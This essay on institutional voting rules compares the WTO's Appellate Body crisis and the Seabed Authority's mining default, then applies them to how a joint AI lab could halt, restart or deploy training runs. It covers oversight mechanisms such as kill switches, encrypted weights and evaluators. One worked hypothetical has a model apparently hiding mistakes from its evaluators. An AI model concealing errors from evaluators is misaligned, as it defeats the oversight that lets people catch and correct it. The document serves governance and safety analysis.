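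An objection to a panel now achieves little, as a current case shows. On 24 November 2026, Brazil asked for a panel on American duties of 25 and 12.5 percent, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States objected, so the members did not create the panel that day. If Brazil puts its request on the agenda again, the members must create the panel unless they all, including Brazil, reject it by consensus.

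The parties to a dispute can still act together to delay it. At the same meeting, the members agreed to a request from China and Turkey for more time before considering a report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles. The panel had circulated the report in July.

The deadlines in the rule on retaliation can conflict. If a losing government claims that it has complied, a panel has 90 days to check, but Article 22.6 makes authorization to retaliate automatic only in the first 30 days after the compliance deadline. A winner that waited for the panel might then need an ordinary consensus, which the loser could block. Governments usually avoid this by agreeing, case by case, on the order of the steps. If a lab's rules make a decision automatic for a limited period, that period should be longer than any investigation that has to come first.

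### Appointments that still need consensus

Governments got a right of appeal in exchange for accepting automatic rulings. The Appellate Body has seven seats. Its members serve four-year terms, renewable once, and three of them hear each appeal. Under Article 17.2, vacancies "shall be filled as they arise".

WTO members fill seats on the Appellate Body by ordinary consensus, under Article 2.4 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding. They can't fall back on a vote, because a footnote in the WTO's founding treaty excludes the Dispute Settlement Body from the general rule that allows one. Any single member can therefore block an appointment, though not a ruling.

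The United States has used this power under several presidents. In 2016 it blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member. From 2017 it refused to let the selection of new members begin. As the remaining terms ended, membership fell below the three needed to hear a case, and in December 2019 only one member was left. That member's term ended in November 2020.

Colombia has repeatedly proposed, on behalf of a group of members, that the WTO start filling the seats. By November 2026 the group had 132 of the 166 members, and the United States had turned down its proposal 102 times.

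The drafters anticipated this kind of problem with panels. If the parties can't agree on panelists within 20 days, Article 8.7 lets either of them ask the WTO's director-general to appoint the panel. The drafters wrote no such fallback for the Appellate Body, perhaps because they thought no member would refuse to appoint judges to a court that all the members had just created.

### Appeals that nobody can hear

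Under Article 16.4, the members can't adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending. Without an Appellate Body to hear it, the appeal stays pending indefinitely. A losing government can therefore block a report by appealing, which trade lawyers call an "appeal into the void". Such appeals in effect restore the veto that governments had under the GATT.

The best-known example is the dispute over American duties on Chinese goods, described in *이러려고 7년을 막았나…美 반대로 전원공석인 WTO 상소기구, 슈퍼301조 발동시 제동장치 없어*, a February 2026 South Korean news report by 도. In 2018 and 2019 the United States put extra duties of 7.5 to 25 percent on about $370 billion of Chinese imports. China complained, and in September 2020 a panel found that the duties China had challenged broke WTO rules. The United States appealed, so the ruling never became final. The duties stayed in place after the administration changed in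 2021.

In September 2026, the director of the WTO's legal affairs division said there had been 25 appeals into the void, including four in the past year, Mail & Guardian reported.

Most disputes don't end this way. In the two years to March 2026, members brought 22 new cases, adopted panel reports in five disputes without an appeal, and resolved eight others among themselves, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The director-general said this was how the system was intended to work. It's hard to know how good the settlements were, though, because a government with a strong case that expected an appeal into the void might have accepted less than a final ruling would have given it.

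Some WTO members have built a substitute for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which began in 2020. Participants promise each other to send appeals to arbitrators instead of to the Appellate Body, which can't hear them. The arrangement rests on Article 25 of the dispute rules, which lets parties agree to binding arbitration. The Dispute Settlement Body doesn't need to adopt an award, and the winner can still seek retaliation under Article 22.

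The arrangement had 61 members by March 2026 and had resolved two appeals. The director-general argued that the members' promise not to appeal to the empty Appellate Body matters more than the number of cases. This is reasonable, since a losing government that can't stall has less reason to appeal. But the arrangement works only between governments that have joined, and the United States has not. If a panel rules in Brazil's favor on the American duties, the United States can stall the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body.

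### The American complaints

American governments have several complaints about the Appellate Body. In a February 2020 report, the US Trade Representative's office (USTR) accused it of repeatedly breaking the 90-day limit on appeals, which it had generally respected before 2011. The office also objects to "advisory opinions", remarks on points of law that a case doesn't require. USTR's *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of the WTO Dispute Settlement Body* calls them an apparent attempt to "make law". The United States also complains that Appellate Body members kept hearing cases after their terms had ended and treated past rulings almost as binding precedent.

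The most serious complaint is that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that governments never agreed to. In October 2026 the United States listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

Article 17.5 supports the complaint about deadlines, since it provides that "in no case" may an appeal take more than 90 days. Defenders of the Appellate Body reply that it had too few resources for its workload. The American refusals can't explain delays that began around 2011, but they did leave fewer people to hear appeals after 2017.

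It is harder to judge whether the Appellate Body invented obligations. The dispute rules forbid rulings that add to or reduce members' rights and obligations. But the trade agreements are vague in places, and whoever applies a vague provision has to choose a meaning that some governments will say they never accepted. A few other members share some of the American concerns. The 132 members that want appointments answer that the treaty obliges members to fill the seats, and that talks about reform are no reason to leave them empty. The United States says it can't accept a fully working Appellate Body while those talks continue.

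The United States may also have a less principled motive, since many rulings restricted the measures it uses to protect its industries. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, complained in January 2026 that his country had often had to change its laws to fit decisions made in Geneva. The legal complaints could still be right, but faster appeals alone would probably not satisfy the United States.

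Reverse consensus may itself have contributed to the crisis. Under GATT, a government that disagreed with a ruling could block that one ruling, but a WTO member would need the winner's help to do so. In theory, three-quarters of the members can override a ruling's reading of the treaty by adopting their own, but they decide almost everything by consensus, so the winner could obstruct that too. This left the United States with a veto over appointments, which affects every case at once. According to *Arrested Norm Development*, members now see reviving the dialogue between governments and judges as a key part of reform.

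Another idea is to end appeals. Empty seats on the Appellate Body would then make no difference, but a panel's mistakes would be much harder to correct. In October 2026 the members held an information session on ways to make panel reports final.

### Finding the ordinary decisions behind an automatic rule

The WTO's drafters made rulings nearly impossible to block, but appeals still needed judges, whom members could appoint only by consensus. Someone drafting an automatic rule should therefore list every ordinary decision the rule depends on and ask how a hostile member could exploit each one.

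Suppose a joint AI lab halts a training run whenever its safety officer reports a danger, unless all ten members agree to continue. A government that dislikes halts can't stop the report, but it may be able to block the appointment of the next safety officer, hold up the officer's budget or keep the officer away from the computers. The agreement could keep the old officer in place until a successor arrives and carry over last year's budget if the members don't adopt a new one. It could also let an outsider fill the post if the members haven't done so after 20 days, as the WTO's director-general can do with seats on dispute panels.

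The agreement should also say what happens if the post is empty anyway. The WTO's rule benefits the losing government when seats are empty, so governments that expect to lose have a reason to keep them empty. If Article 16.4 had allowed the members to adopt a panel's report once an appeal had gone 90 days without a decision, losing governments would have had good reason to keep the Appellate Body staffed. For the lab, a rule that stops large training runs while the post is empty would discourage members that want to train from blocking an appointment. But it would tempt members that want a halt to block one, so the outside appointment is the safer remedy.

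### A default that favors seabed mining

The WTO's default protects a ruling from the government that lost, while the default at the International Seabed Authority protects a mining plan from almost everyone. The Authority has 172 members and manages the minerals on the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. Companies are mostly interested in nodules that contain metals such as manganese and cobalt.

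A company needs a government to sponsor it, and has to submit a "plan of work" for either exploration or exploitation, which means commercial mining. The Legal and Technical Commission, a body of experts, reviews the plan and advises the Authority's Council of 36 states. The voting rule is in a 1994 agreement that changed the original treaty, printed in the Official Journal of the European Communities' *Agreement relating to the implementation of part XI* (1994). For voting purposes, it sorts most of the Council into four chambers:

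| Chamber | Seats | Who sits in it |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 4 | Large users or importers of the minerals |
| Investors | 4 | States from among the eight that have invested most in seabed mining |
| Exporters | 4 | Major exporters of the same minerals |
| Developing states | Varies | Six that represent special interests, such as island states, and any others elected for regional balance |

Industrial countries elected for regional balance vote but belong to no chamber.

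The number of votes needed depends on what the Commission recommends. If it recommends a plan, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds of the members voting reject it, including a majority in *each* chamber. If it recommends against the plan, or makes no recommendation, the plan needs the Council's ordinary majority for matters of substance. That is two-thirds of the members voting, without a majority against in any chamber. With all 36 members voting, the numbers are as follows:

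| | Commission recommends the plan | Commission does not recommend it |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that decide the matter | 24 to reject, with a majority in every chamber | 24 to approve, with no chamber's majority against |
| How few can save or stop the plan | Two members of one four-member chamber can save it | Three members of one four-member chamber can stop it |
| If the Council doesn't decide | The plan passes, normally after 60 days | The plan doesn't pass |

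A recommended plan could therefore survive a vote of 34 to 2 against it if, for example, both supporters were among the four investors. Both would have to vote, because if they abstained, the other two investors would be a majority of those voting in that chamber.

The original treaty also has a useful rule for classifying decisions, which the 1994 agreement left in place. If Council members disagree about which threshold applies, they use the higher one unless the Council decides otherwise by that same threshold. This avoids the Security Council's arguments about who may choose the category, but it helps members who want to block the proposal.

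### Who wanted the rule

The default predates the 1994 negotiations. Under the 1982 text of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a recommended plan passed unless a member objected within 14 days. If the objection survived a conciliation procedure, the Council could reject the plan only by a consensus of its members, not counting the states that had applied for the plan or sponsored it. Any one of the remaining members could save the plan, so the present rule is slightly less favorable to miners on this point.

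The United States refused to sign the 1982 treaty because of its rules on seabed mining. A commentary in the U.S. Senate's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1994) describes the U.S. objections to the Council. The seats reserved for developing countries and for regional balance would probably have given developing countries a majority. The United States and other industrial countries wanted special voting rights for the states with the largest economic interests, and the United States also wanted guaranteed access for American companies.

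They got much of this. The 1994 agreement reserved a consumer seat for the country with the largest economy at the time, the United States. According to the commentary, the approval rule makes the Council act on time and lets two members of the consumer or investor chamber secure a plan's approval. The rule's wording would also let two exporters do this, but they mine the same metals on land and so have less reason to help a competitor.

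Developing countries asked for a chamber too. The industrial countries opposed this, arguing that developing countries already had enough seats to protect themselves. The compromise put the developing members of the Council in one large chamber, where, by the American estimate, eleven votes instead of the usual thirteen could block an ordinary decision.

A decent argument for this kind of default is that a company has to spend a lot on surveys before it knows whether a site is worth mining, and it may not start if a political majority can refuse the plan for any reason. The argument depends on the experts being good at spotting bad plans, because the Council can do very little to stop a plan once they have recommended it.

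### How plans have fared

By July 2026 the Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). In a typical case, a Chinese applicant submitted a plan in May 2010 and the Council approved it 14 months later on the Commission's recommendation, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Decision of the Council relating to an application for approval* (2011). The Council is not known to have rejected any recommended plan.

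This isn't strong evidence that the default mattered. The Council prefers consensus, and exploration is much less controversial than mining. A real test would be a plan that most of the Council opposed, and the Authority has not yet approved any commercial mining.

An exploration contract lasts 15 years and gives the holder exclusive rights and priority for mining the same area. It is also hard for the Authority to refuse an extension. Under the agreement, it "shall" extend a contract for up to five years at a time if the holder has tried in good faith to prepare for mining but could not finish for reasons beyond its control, or if mining would not yet be profitable.

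### The moratorium campaign

By August 2026, 46 states supported a moratorium on deep-sea mining, according to *Greenpeace*, a text by the campaign group on Ekolist.cz. The group wants a pause at least until scientists have reliably assessed the effects, and says the damage could last for centuries.

These states are about a quarter of the Authority's members. To impose a moratorium through the Council, they would need 24 votes if every member voted. Even then, three of the four members of the investors' chamber could block it, while two are enough to save a recommended mining plan.

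Supporters of a moratorium have more power over the mining code, the rules for commercial mining that the Authority has been negotiating for years. The Council can adopt the code only by consensus, so any Council member can hold it up. The Authority ended its 2026 annual session without a code (blue News, *Deep-sea mining*, 2026).

But the 1994 agreement limits what they can achieve by delay. A state whose company plans to apply for mining can ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the plan on the basis of the treaty's general principles. According to the American commentary, the drafters didn't want slow rule-making to hold up mining. Nauru, a Pacific island state that sponsors a mining company, made such a request in 2021, and the deadline passed in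 July 2023.

Members disagree about what the clause requires. The International Seabed Authority's *Co-Facilitators Briefing Note* (2023) asks whether the Council may reject a plan after considering it. The word "shall" suggests that it can't, but considering a plan would have little point if the Council had to approve it.

Campaigners have therefore concentrated on the Commission. Greenpeace International (2023) claims wide agreement that the treaties don't require the Commission to recommend either approval or rejection, and Pew Charitable Trusts (2023) says the Council emphasized this in March 2023. If the Commission makes no recommendation, supporters of the plan need 24 votes. Pew also discusses a Council directive that would set conditions for approving any plan, such as a finished mining code. But that directive would also be a decision of substance, so three investors could block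 it too.

### The route around the Authority

The United States never ratified the treaty, despite the seat it had negotiated. It was a provisional member of the Authority until November 1998 and has not been a member since. In April 2025 President Trump ordered his government to speed up permits for deep-sea mining, including in international waters, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). The Metals Company, which holds exploration contracts through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, then sought to mine under American law.

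The Commission began an inquiry into whether contractors had broken their obligations to the Authority. The Council considered the inquiry in March 2026 but still could not finish the mining code, according to A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026). In July the Council nevertheless extended a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. Greenpeace identifies the contract holder as the company's Nauruan subsidiary.

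The two subsidiaries have also become the first contractors to take the Authority to an international court. The case tests the legal limits of the Authority's discretion, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). Even a vote to reject a plan by 24 members and a majority in every chamber might not be final, because the 1994 agreement sends disputes over rejections to the treaty's dispute procedures.

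A generous approval rule was not enough to keep the United States in the Authority or to stop a contractor from seeking permits elsewhere. The unfinished mining code may be part of the reason. The default makes a recommended plan easy to approve, but investors may also want to know the royalties and environmental rules in advance, and those require consensus.

### Who controls the recommendation

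If the Commission can't reach consensus, it decides by a majority of its members voting. One expert's vote can therefore determine whether a plan needs two supporters on the Council or 24. The choice of experts and the rules they work under are thus at least as important as the Council's threshold.

A lab would create the same situation if it deployed every model that its technical panel recommended, unless two-thirds of the members objected. Governments that couldn't win the vote on deployment would try to influence the panel. The founders should therefore decide who appoints the panel, what majority it needs, whether it can decline to make a recommendation, and whether a missed deadline counts as one.

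A joint lab also needs a rule for the period before it has agreed on its safety standards. The Authority's treaty lets applications go forward without finished rules, so members that want strict ones can't stop an application by delaying the rules. If a lab instead forbade deployment until the standards existed, any member able to block the standards could block every deployment. Writing temporary standards into the founding agreement would leave both sides with less to gain from stalling.

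## Writing the rules for a joint AI lab

Seven European governments are setting up a joint AI lab, and researchers have published plans for such labs since 2023. One of the most detailed plans requires two-thirds of the votes to deploy a model but has no rule for halting a training run, so anyone drafting a joint lab's rules has little to copy.

### Voting rules in the existing plans

Some early proposals would let only a joint lab train the most powerful models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) mentions three: Tolga Bilge's Joint AI Safety Laboratory, a Multinational AGI Consortium, and a joint lab proposed by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others. The first two would have the sole right to train models above a fixed amount of computing power, and the third would have it above a certain level of risk. The paper also proposes its own treaty, under which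 a network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable, so experts would make a decision that a lab's members would otherwise have to vote on.

William MacAskill goes into more detail about votes in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. MacAskill calls the note work in progress and has become more hesitant about the idea since he first wrote it. His plan has nine founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and votes follow ownership:

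- The United States owns 52 percent.
- The other eight founders own 15 percent between them.
- Countries that agree not to train frontier models share 10 percent.
- Later members can buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies that buy a share get no votes.

Most decisions require a simple majority, but "major decisions" require two-thirds. Major decisions include deploying a model, releasing its weights, enforcing the lab's agreements and amending the treaty.

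Neither halting a run nor restarting one is on the list of major decisions, so both seem to be ordinary decisions, which the United States could make alone. The other members couldn't halt a run that the United States wanted to continue. Halting is therefore easier than deploying only for the United States, apparently by accident. The omission is odd because MacAskill thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. A government that opposed a halt could also argue that the halt was "enforcement" of the lab's safety policy and needed a two-thirds vote.

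The two-thirds rule also leaves unclear whether the threshold applies to all ownership, including unsold shares, or only to shares that carry votes. Suppose that only the founders have votes so far. If all ownership counts, the United States needs 14.7 points beyond its own 52, which is nearly all of the 15 points the other founders hold. If only shares with votes count, it has 52 of 67 points, or 78 percent, and needs no other founder's support. MacAskill's summary prevents the United States from deciding alone by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree, but his draft treaty leaves that condition out.

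The plan's hardware might matter more than its votes. Every founding member's leaders would have access to kill switches in the data centers, so any one of the nine could perhaps stop a run. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept this, and suggests a milder version in which each founder could destroy only its own chips. The lab would also encrypt its models' weights and split them among the founders, and decrypting them would require six founders to agree. If the lab stored a halted model this way, restarting the run would also require six founders to agree, regardless of the vote.

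MacAskill modeled his plan on Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network in the 1960s. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. For some of these, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent if members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them for good. Intelsat's threshold depended on the type of decision and on how long members had disagreed, but the study mentions no rule that made stopping something easier than starting it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

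The study left the choice of supermajorities for an AGI project to later work. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), MacAskill proposed giving other countries real influence over only a few decisions. Another note in the series proposes that the United States pause frontier development for a fixed period of one month when AI crosses agreed thresholds, while countries draft treaties.

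*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a plan to halt AI development generally, comes closest to a rule that makes stopping easier than starting. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. Their draft treaty, for a coalition led by the United States and China, would ban the largest training runs. A medium-sized run would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, but the coalition's technical body could order a pause if it saw worrying behavior, and would decide when the run could resume.

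Two governments must therefore consent before a run starts, while one expert body can order a pause. But either government can veto that body's decisions. The draft doesn't exempt pauses, so a government could apparently veto a pause of its own run.

The head of the technical body can also change the limits on training immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it. So if the change tightens the limits, either government could undo it by withholding approval, although neither could loosen the original limits alone.

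### Europe's joint lab

France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched a project to build a joint AI lab on 2 December 2026. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) presents it as a public-private venture. One aim is to rely less on American and Chinese providers, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The lab should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

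The seven governments plan to form a consortium that will be the shareholder of a nonprofit lab, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. Neither body exists yet. The governments are considering contributing 100 million hours of processor time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running constantly. The lab will choose its own projects and divide the computing time among them.

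The launch reports don't mention voting rules. The two-part structure complicates the choice of rules, because governments would vote in the consortium while the lab's managers ran the experiments. The founders will have to decide whether the consortium can halt a particular run or can only use the much slower methods of replacing the managers and withholding computing time.

Other governments want an international body to oversee AI companies. Norway's prime minister compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). When Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported on the call, twenty-two leaders had endorsed it, but the leaders of the United States and China had not. Their statement proposes standards and verification, but not a joint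 lab.

### A lab with five members

Suppose five governments own a lab. Member A has 52 percent of the votes, as the United States would in MacAskill's plan. B has 16 percent, C and D have 12 percent each, and E has 8 percent. All thresholds below are shares of total votes.

| Votes required | Who can pass a proposal | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| 85 percent | A and B with any two others | A alone, B alone, or any two members |
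| 70 percent | A with any two others | A alone, or any three of the others |
| More than 50 percent | A alone | A alone |
| 30 percent | A alone, or any three of the others | A with any two others |

If deployment needs 85 percent of the votes, B can block it alone, just as A can, with less than a third of A's votes. If a halt needs a simple majority, A can order one alone, but the other four can't order one without A. Lowering the threshold for a halt to 30 percent lets any three of those four stop a run, and A can still stop one alone.

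With a threshold of 33 percent, C, D and E would be one point short of the votes needed to halt a run. Under the 30 percent rule, they would lose that power if A bought three of E's eight points, leaving them with 29. A lab that sells shares in stages, as MacAskill's would, could change who can halt a run without anyone voting to change the rule. The founders could avoid this by letting either 30 percent of the votes or any three members order a halt.

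### Following one halt

Forty days into a 90-day training run, the evaluators who test the lab's models for dangerous abilities report that the model seems to be hiding mistakes from them. C, D and E want to halt the run. A and B think the test is faulty. The agreement requires 30 percent of the vote to halt a run and 85 percent to restart it or deploy a model.

A could argue that a proposal to halt a run is a change to the training plan, which takes a simple majority. If that argument succeeds, A can vote the proposal down and the run continues. The agreement could prevent this by defining a halt as any proposal to stop the computers working on a named run, or to cut their number by more than half. If the definition still leaves doubt, the run should stop while a legal officer decides, within perhaps two days, how to classify the proposal. The Seabed Authority's rule of using the higher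 threshold in doubtful cases would be wrong here because it would keep the run going.

The definition of a halt also has to be narrow. Otherwise the smaller members could use 30 percent of the votes to block the purchase of new chips or the hiring of a director by calling the block a halt.

*The vote needed to restart.* C, D and E vote to stop the run, and their 32 percent of the votes is enough. Two weeks later the evaluators find that the test was partly at fault, and C changes its mind. A, B and C now want to restart the run, but they have 80 percent of the votes and restarting requires 85. D and E can therefore keep the run stopped indefinitely with 20 percent, although they couldn't have stopped it with that share.

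An 85 percent rule for restarting could also discourage A from halting a run. If A is worried about a run, it can order the halt alone, but once the problem is fixed it can't restart the run without B. B could demand more computing time in return for its vote. If A expects this, it might let a run it has doubts about continue, or order an unofficial "maintenance break" that the evaluators don't oversee.

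Requiring 70 percent to restart would solve the problem in both cases. A, B and C could restart with 80 percent, and A wouldn't need B if two other members sided with A.

*Whether the halt expires.* The agreement could instead end the halt after 14 days unless members extend it. The effect depends on how many votes an extension needs:

| Rule for ending the halt | Who can keep the run stopped |
|---|---|
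| No expiry; 85 percent to restart | A alone, B alone, or any two members |
| No expiry; simple majority to restart | A alone |
| Expires after 14 days; 85 percent to extend | A and B with any two others |
| Expires after 14 days; simple majority to extend | A alone |
| Expires after 14 days; 30 percent to extend | A alone, or any three of the others |

With the 85 percent rule for extensions, C, D and E get only two weeks of investigation unless they persuade A and B. With the 30 percent rule, they can renew the halt every two weeks as long as they agree with each other. If every member takes a side, this is almost the same as an open-ended halt that needs a little over 70 percent to lift.

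The difference is that renewing a halt takes some effort. If E loses interest and abstains, C and D have only 24 percent, which is too little to renew the halt, so it expires. If the halt is open-ended, E's abstention helps keep the run stopped, because A and B have only 68 percent, which is too little to restart it. Members that want a halt must therefore keep finding votes for it if it expires, while under an open-ended halt the members that want to restart must find the votes.

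A lab could also borrow Intelsat's falling threshold. Restarting a halted run might take 85 percent of the vote in the first month, 70 percent in the second and 60 percent after that. A would need B and two others at first, then any two members, and finally any one. A could never restart the run alone, but two small members couldn't block a restart forever. As with a halt that expires, A could wait instead of cooperating with the investigation. To prevent this, the agreement could pause the schedule until the evaluators had seen everything they asked for.

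*Whether changing the safeguards counts as deployment.* Suppose the run resumes and finishes, and every member except E votes to deploy the model with a filter that blocks help with cyberattacks. Three months later, A wants to remove the filter for its own military. If this counts as a routine update, A can approve it alone, and the lab will be supplying an unfiltered model that B, C and D never agreed to.

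Requiring 30 percent of the vote to add a safeguard and 85 percent to remove one works better than treating every change as a new deployment. If every change counted as a deployment, fixing a small error would need 85 percent, and B could block a stricter filter. For changes that add some safeguards and remove others, the evaluators could compare the new version with the one that members approved. If the new version is better at anything on an agreed list of dangerous tasks, members would have to approve it as a deployment.

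MacAskill's draft treaty covers part of this by making limits on the model's "constitution" (the principles it has to follow) a major decision. But a filter added around the model may not be part of its constitution. The draft also doesn't define deployment, so it's unclear whether the lab's own researchers could use a model to help build the next one without a vote. This seems like a big gap, since Forethought's plan restricts training outside the lab specifically to keep AI from automating AI research.

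If a simple majority appoints the evaluators, A can choose people who rarely find a problem. If appointments need 85 percent of the vote, B can keep the posts empty, as the United States did at the WTO's Appellate Body. At 70 percent, A needs the support of two other members, and any three of the others can reject its candidates. As with a safety officer, an outside body could fill any empty posts.

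Another option is to let each member with at least 10 percent of the votes name one evaluator, and let any two evaluators stop a run for three days. Scher and colleagues do something similar with their American and Chinese inspectors. The evaluators would probably be less neutral, but no member could keep all the others' evaluators out.

The agreement also has to specify what the evaluators must show. Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement about this. The researcher Righetti points out that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer hard biology questions may not be able to help a beginner make a weapon. He wants tests that would clearly justify a pause. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil instead want developers to provide evidence that a model is safe. Britain's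 AI Security Institute has said that current tests can't certify safety.

On day 40 of the invented run, nobody can show that the model is dangerous or that it is safe. The run would continue if the rules require proof of danger to halt it, but would have to stop if they require proof of safety to continue. The choice between these two rules could easily matter more than whether a halt takes 30 or 50 percent of the vote.

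### Where the comparison with treaty bodies breaks down

The most obvious difference is that the lab has to decide faster than treaty bodies, which usually have months. If the invented lab took even the snapback's 30 days, a warning on day 40 would lead to a halt on day 70, when most of the training would be done. The lab's members also know less before they vote. Scher and colleagues note that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before someone trains it, whereas the parties to the Montreal Protocol could study a chemical before voting on it.

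Their draft treaty has much shorter deadlines than most. A government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and must open a suspected site within 24 hours of a call for an inspection. But both the United States and China have to agree to the inspection first, and the draft sets no deadline for that.

A lab can carry out some decisions faster than a treaty body, because its own staff can switch off a computer in minutes, but only if the government that hosts the computer lets them. In MacAskill's plan, half the computers are in the United States. If C, D and E voted to halt a run on A's territory, A could order the staff to keep going. The 30 percent rule therefore becomes less reliable the more strongly A objects, unless the others can physically stop the run.

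Kill switches are one such means, but they effectively replace the voting rule, because if every member has one, E can stop the run with 8 percent of the votes. The shutdown could also be permanent. Scher and colleagues suggest switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips, though they leave this option out of their draft. If each member could destroy only its own chips, and held them in proportion to its votes, E could slow the run by about 8 percent. C, D and E together could remove about a third of the chips, which might delay the run without stopping it.

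Members could also copy the weights. A country that leaves the IMF can't take the Fund's gold, but a member that leaves the lab might take a copy of a working model. Splitting the encrypted weights among members protects a stored model but gives less protection during training, because the computers need the weights in usable form. A halt should therefore begin with locking the weights, before members argue about what the warning means.

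Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a country that leaves must give 12 months' notice and must give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Without the second condition, the notice period would be of little use to a lab, because a member could finish four 90-day runs on its own computers in that time.

Votes also measure power less well in a lab than in the IMF. According to Forethought's study, the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. The United States needs chips from the Taiwanese company TSMC and chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML. If E made a machine that nobody else could make, it might force a halt by threatening to stop deliveries, even with 8 percent of the votes. The other members would be better off giving E a formal way to raise an alarm than having it do so through a trade dispute.

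Intelsat's founders could also leave difficult questions for later. They started with temporary agreements that favored the United States and renegotiated them a few years later, capping the American share of the votes at 40 percent. The satellite network built under the unfair rules still worked after the rules improved. MacAskill's draft similarly provides for a final arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But the most dangerous training runs might come before then, and a better rule for halts would be useless after a disaster.

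### The case for making halts easier

A mistaken halt usually does less harm than a mistaken deployment, because members can restart a run but can't take back weights that people have downloaded. Suppose a two-week halt costs $50 million and would prevent a possible accident costing $50 billion. The halt is worth it if the chance of the accident is more than one in a thousand. A government could reasonably believe in a chance that small without being able to persuade a majority.

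The obvious worry is false alarms, but a lower threshold doesn't always produce many more of them. Suppose each member of the invented lab recognizes a dangerous run 60 percent of the time, mistakes a safe run for a dangerous one 10 percent of the time, and votes on its own judgment:

| Votes required for a halt | Chance of halting a dangerous run | Chance of halting a safe run |
|---|---|---|
| 85 percent | 23 percent | Less than 0.1 percent |
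| Simple majority | 60 percent | 10 percent |
| 30 percent | 79 percent | 10.3 percent |
| Any one member | 99 percent | 41 percent |

Under a simple majority, whether a run is halted depends entirely on A's judgment. The 30 percent rule also lets three of the smaller members halt it together. Three members seldom make the same mistake at once, so this rule stops many more dangerous runs and adds almost no false alarms. Letting any one member halt a run stops nearly all the dangerous runs, but also two in five safe ones.

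Real members wouldn't judge independently, because they would read the same report from the same evaluators. They would often be wrong together, so the 30 percent rule would help less than the table suggests. Using separate teams of evaluators would make members' judgments more independent and bring the rule's benefit closer to that in the table.

Making it easy to halt a run may also help the lab get started. MacAskill wants to keep any single country from controlling superintelligence, but he would give the United States most of the votes because he thinks it wouldn't join otherwise. Letting three smaller members stop a run for two weeks would limit A's power without giving them control of the lab. They might approve a risky run more readily if they knew they could stop it later, much as the snapback made it easier to lift the sanctions on Iran.

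### The case against

In the table, members vote to halt a run because they think it's dangerous, but they may have other reasons. C's government might have its own AI company that would benefit from a delay, or D might want a larger share of the computing time. A safety concern is a convenient excuse because nobody can quickly disprove it. With a 30 percent threshold, C, D and E could threaten a halt whenever they wanted something from A.

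The lab can make threatening a halt less attractive. Its rules could require members that want a halt to name the test result that worries them, and could require a 70 percent vote for a second halt based on the same result. Members would also gain less from a threat if halts expired automatically. But strict conditions would exclude some real warnings, particularly early ones, when the evaluators have little more than a suspicion.

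A more serious objection is that a halt stops only the joint lab, while its competitors continue. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause could last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If a joint lab had the same lead, six two-week halts would use up nearly half of it. The members might then have to choose between continuing a run they distrust and letting a less careful developer get ahead. Scher and colleagues conclude that a halt has to cover every country.

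MacAskill tries to avoid the problem by giving the lab a monopoly. Members would ban frontier training outside it, and countries that continued such training would lose access to AI-related trade. If this worked, a halt would delay the members, but they would keep their lead. Otherwise, every halt would help the developers that had refused to join.

The work could also move from the joint lab to one of its members. A has more than half the votes and probably the most computers and researchers. If the smaller members halt its runs too often, A can leave and continue alone, and they will have no influence over it. They would therefore have to save their halts for serious cases, which makes their power smaller in practice than it is under the rules. How much smaller depends on what A would lose by leaving, such as the chips and machines that the others supply.

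Switching off a deployed model could expose hospitals or power companies to attack if they rely on it to defend their networks. A rule that makes it easy to halt a training run therefore shouldn't automatically apply to withdrawing a model that people already use. The agreement could let 30 percent of the votes block new customers and new uses immediately, but require a majority to cut off existing ones.
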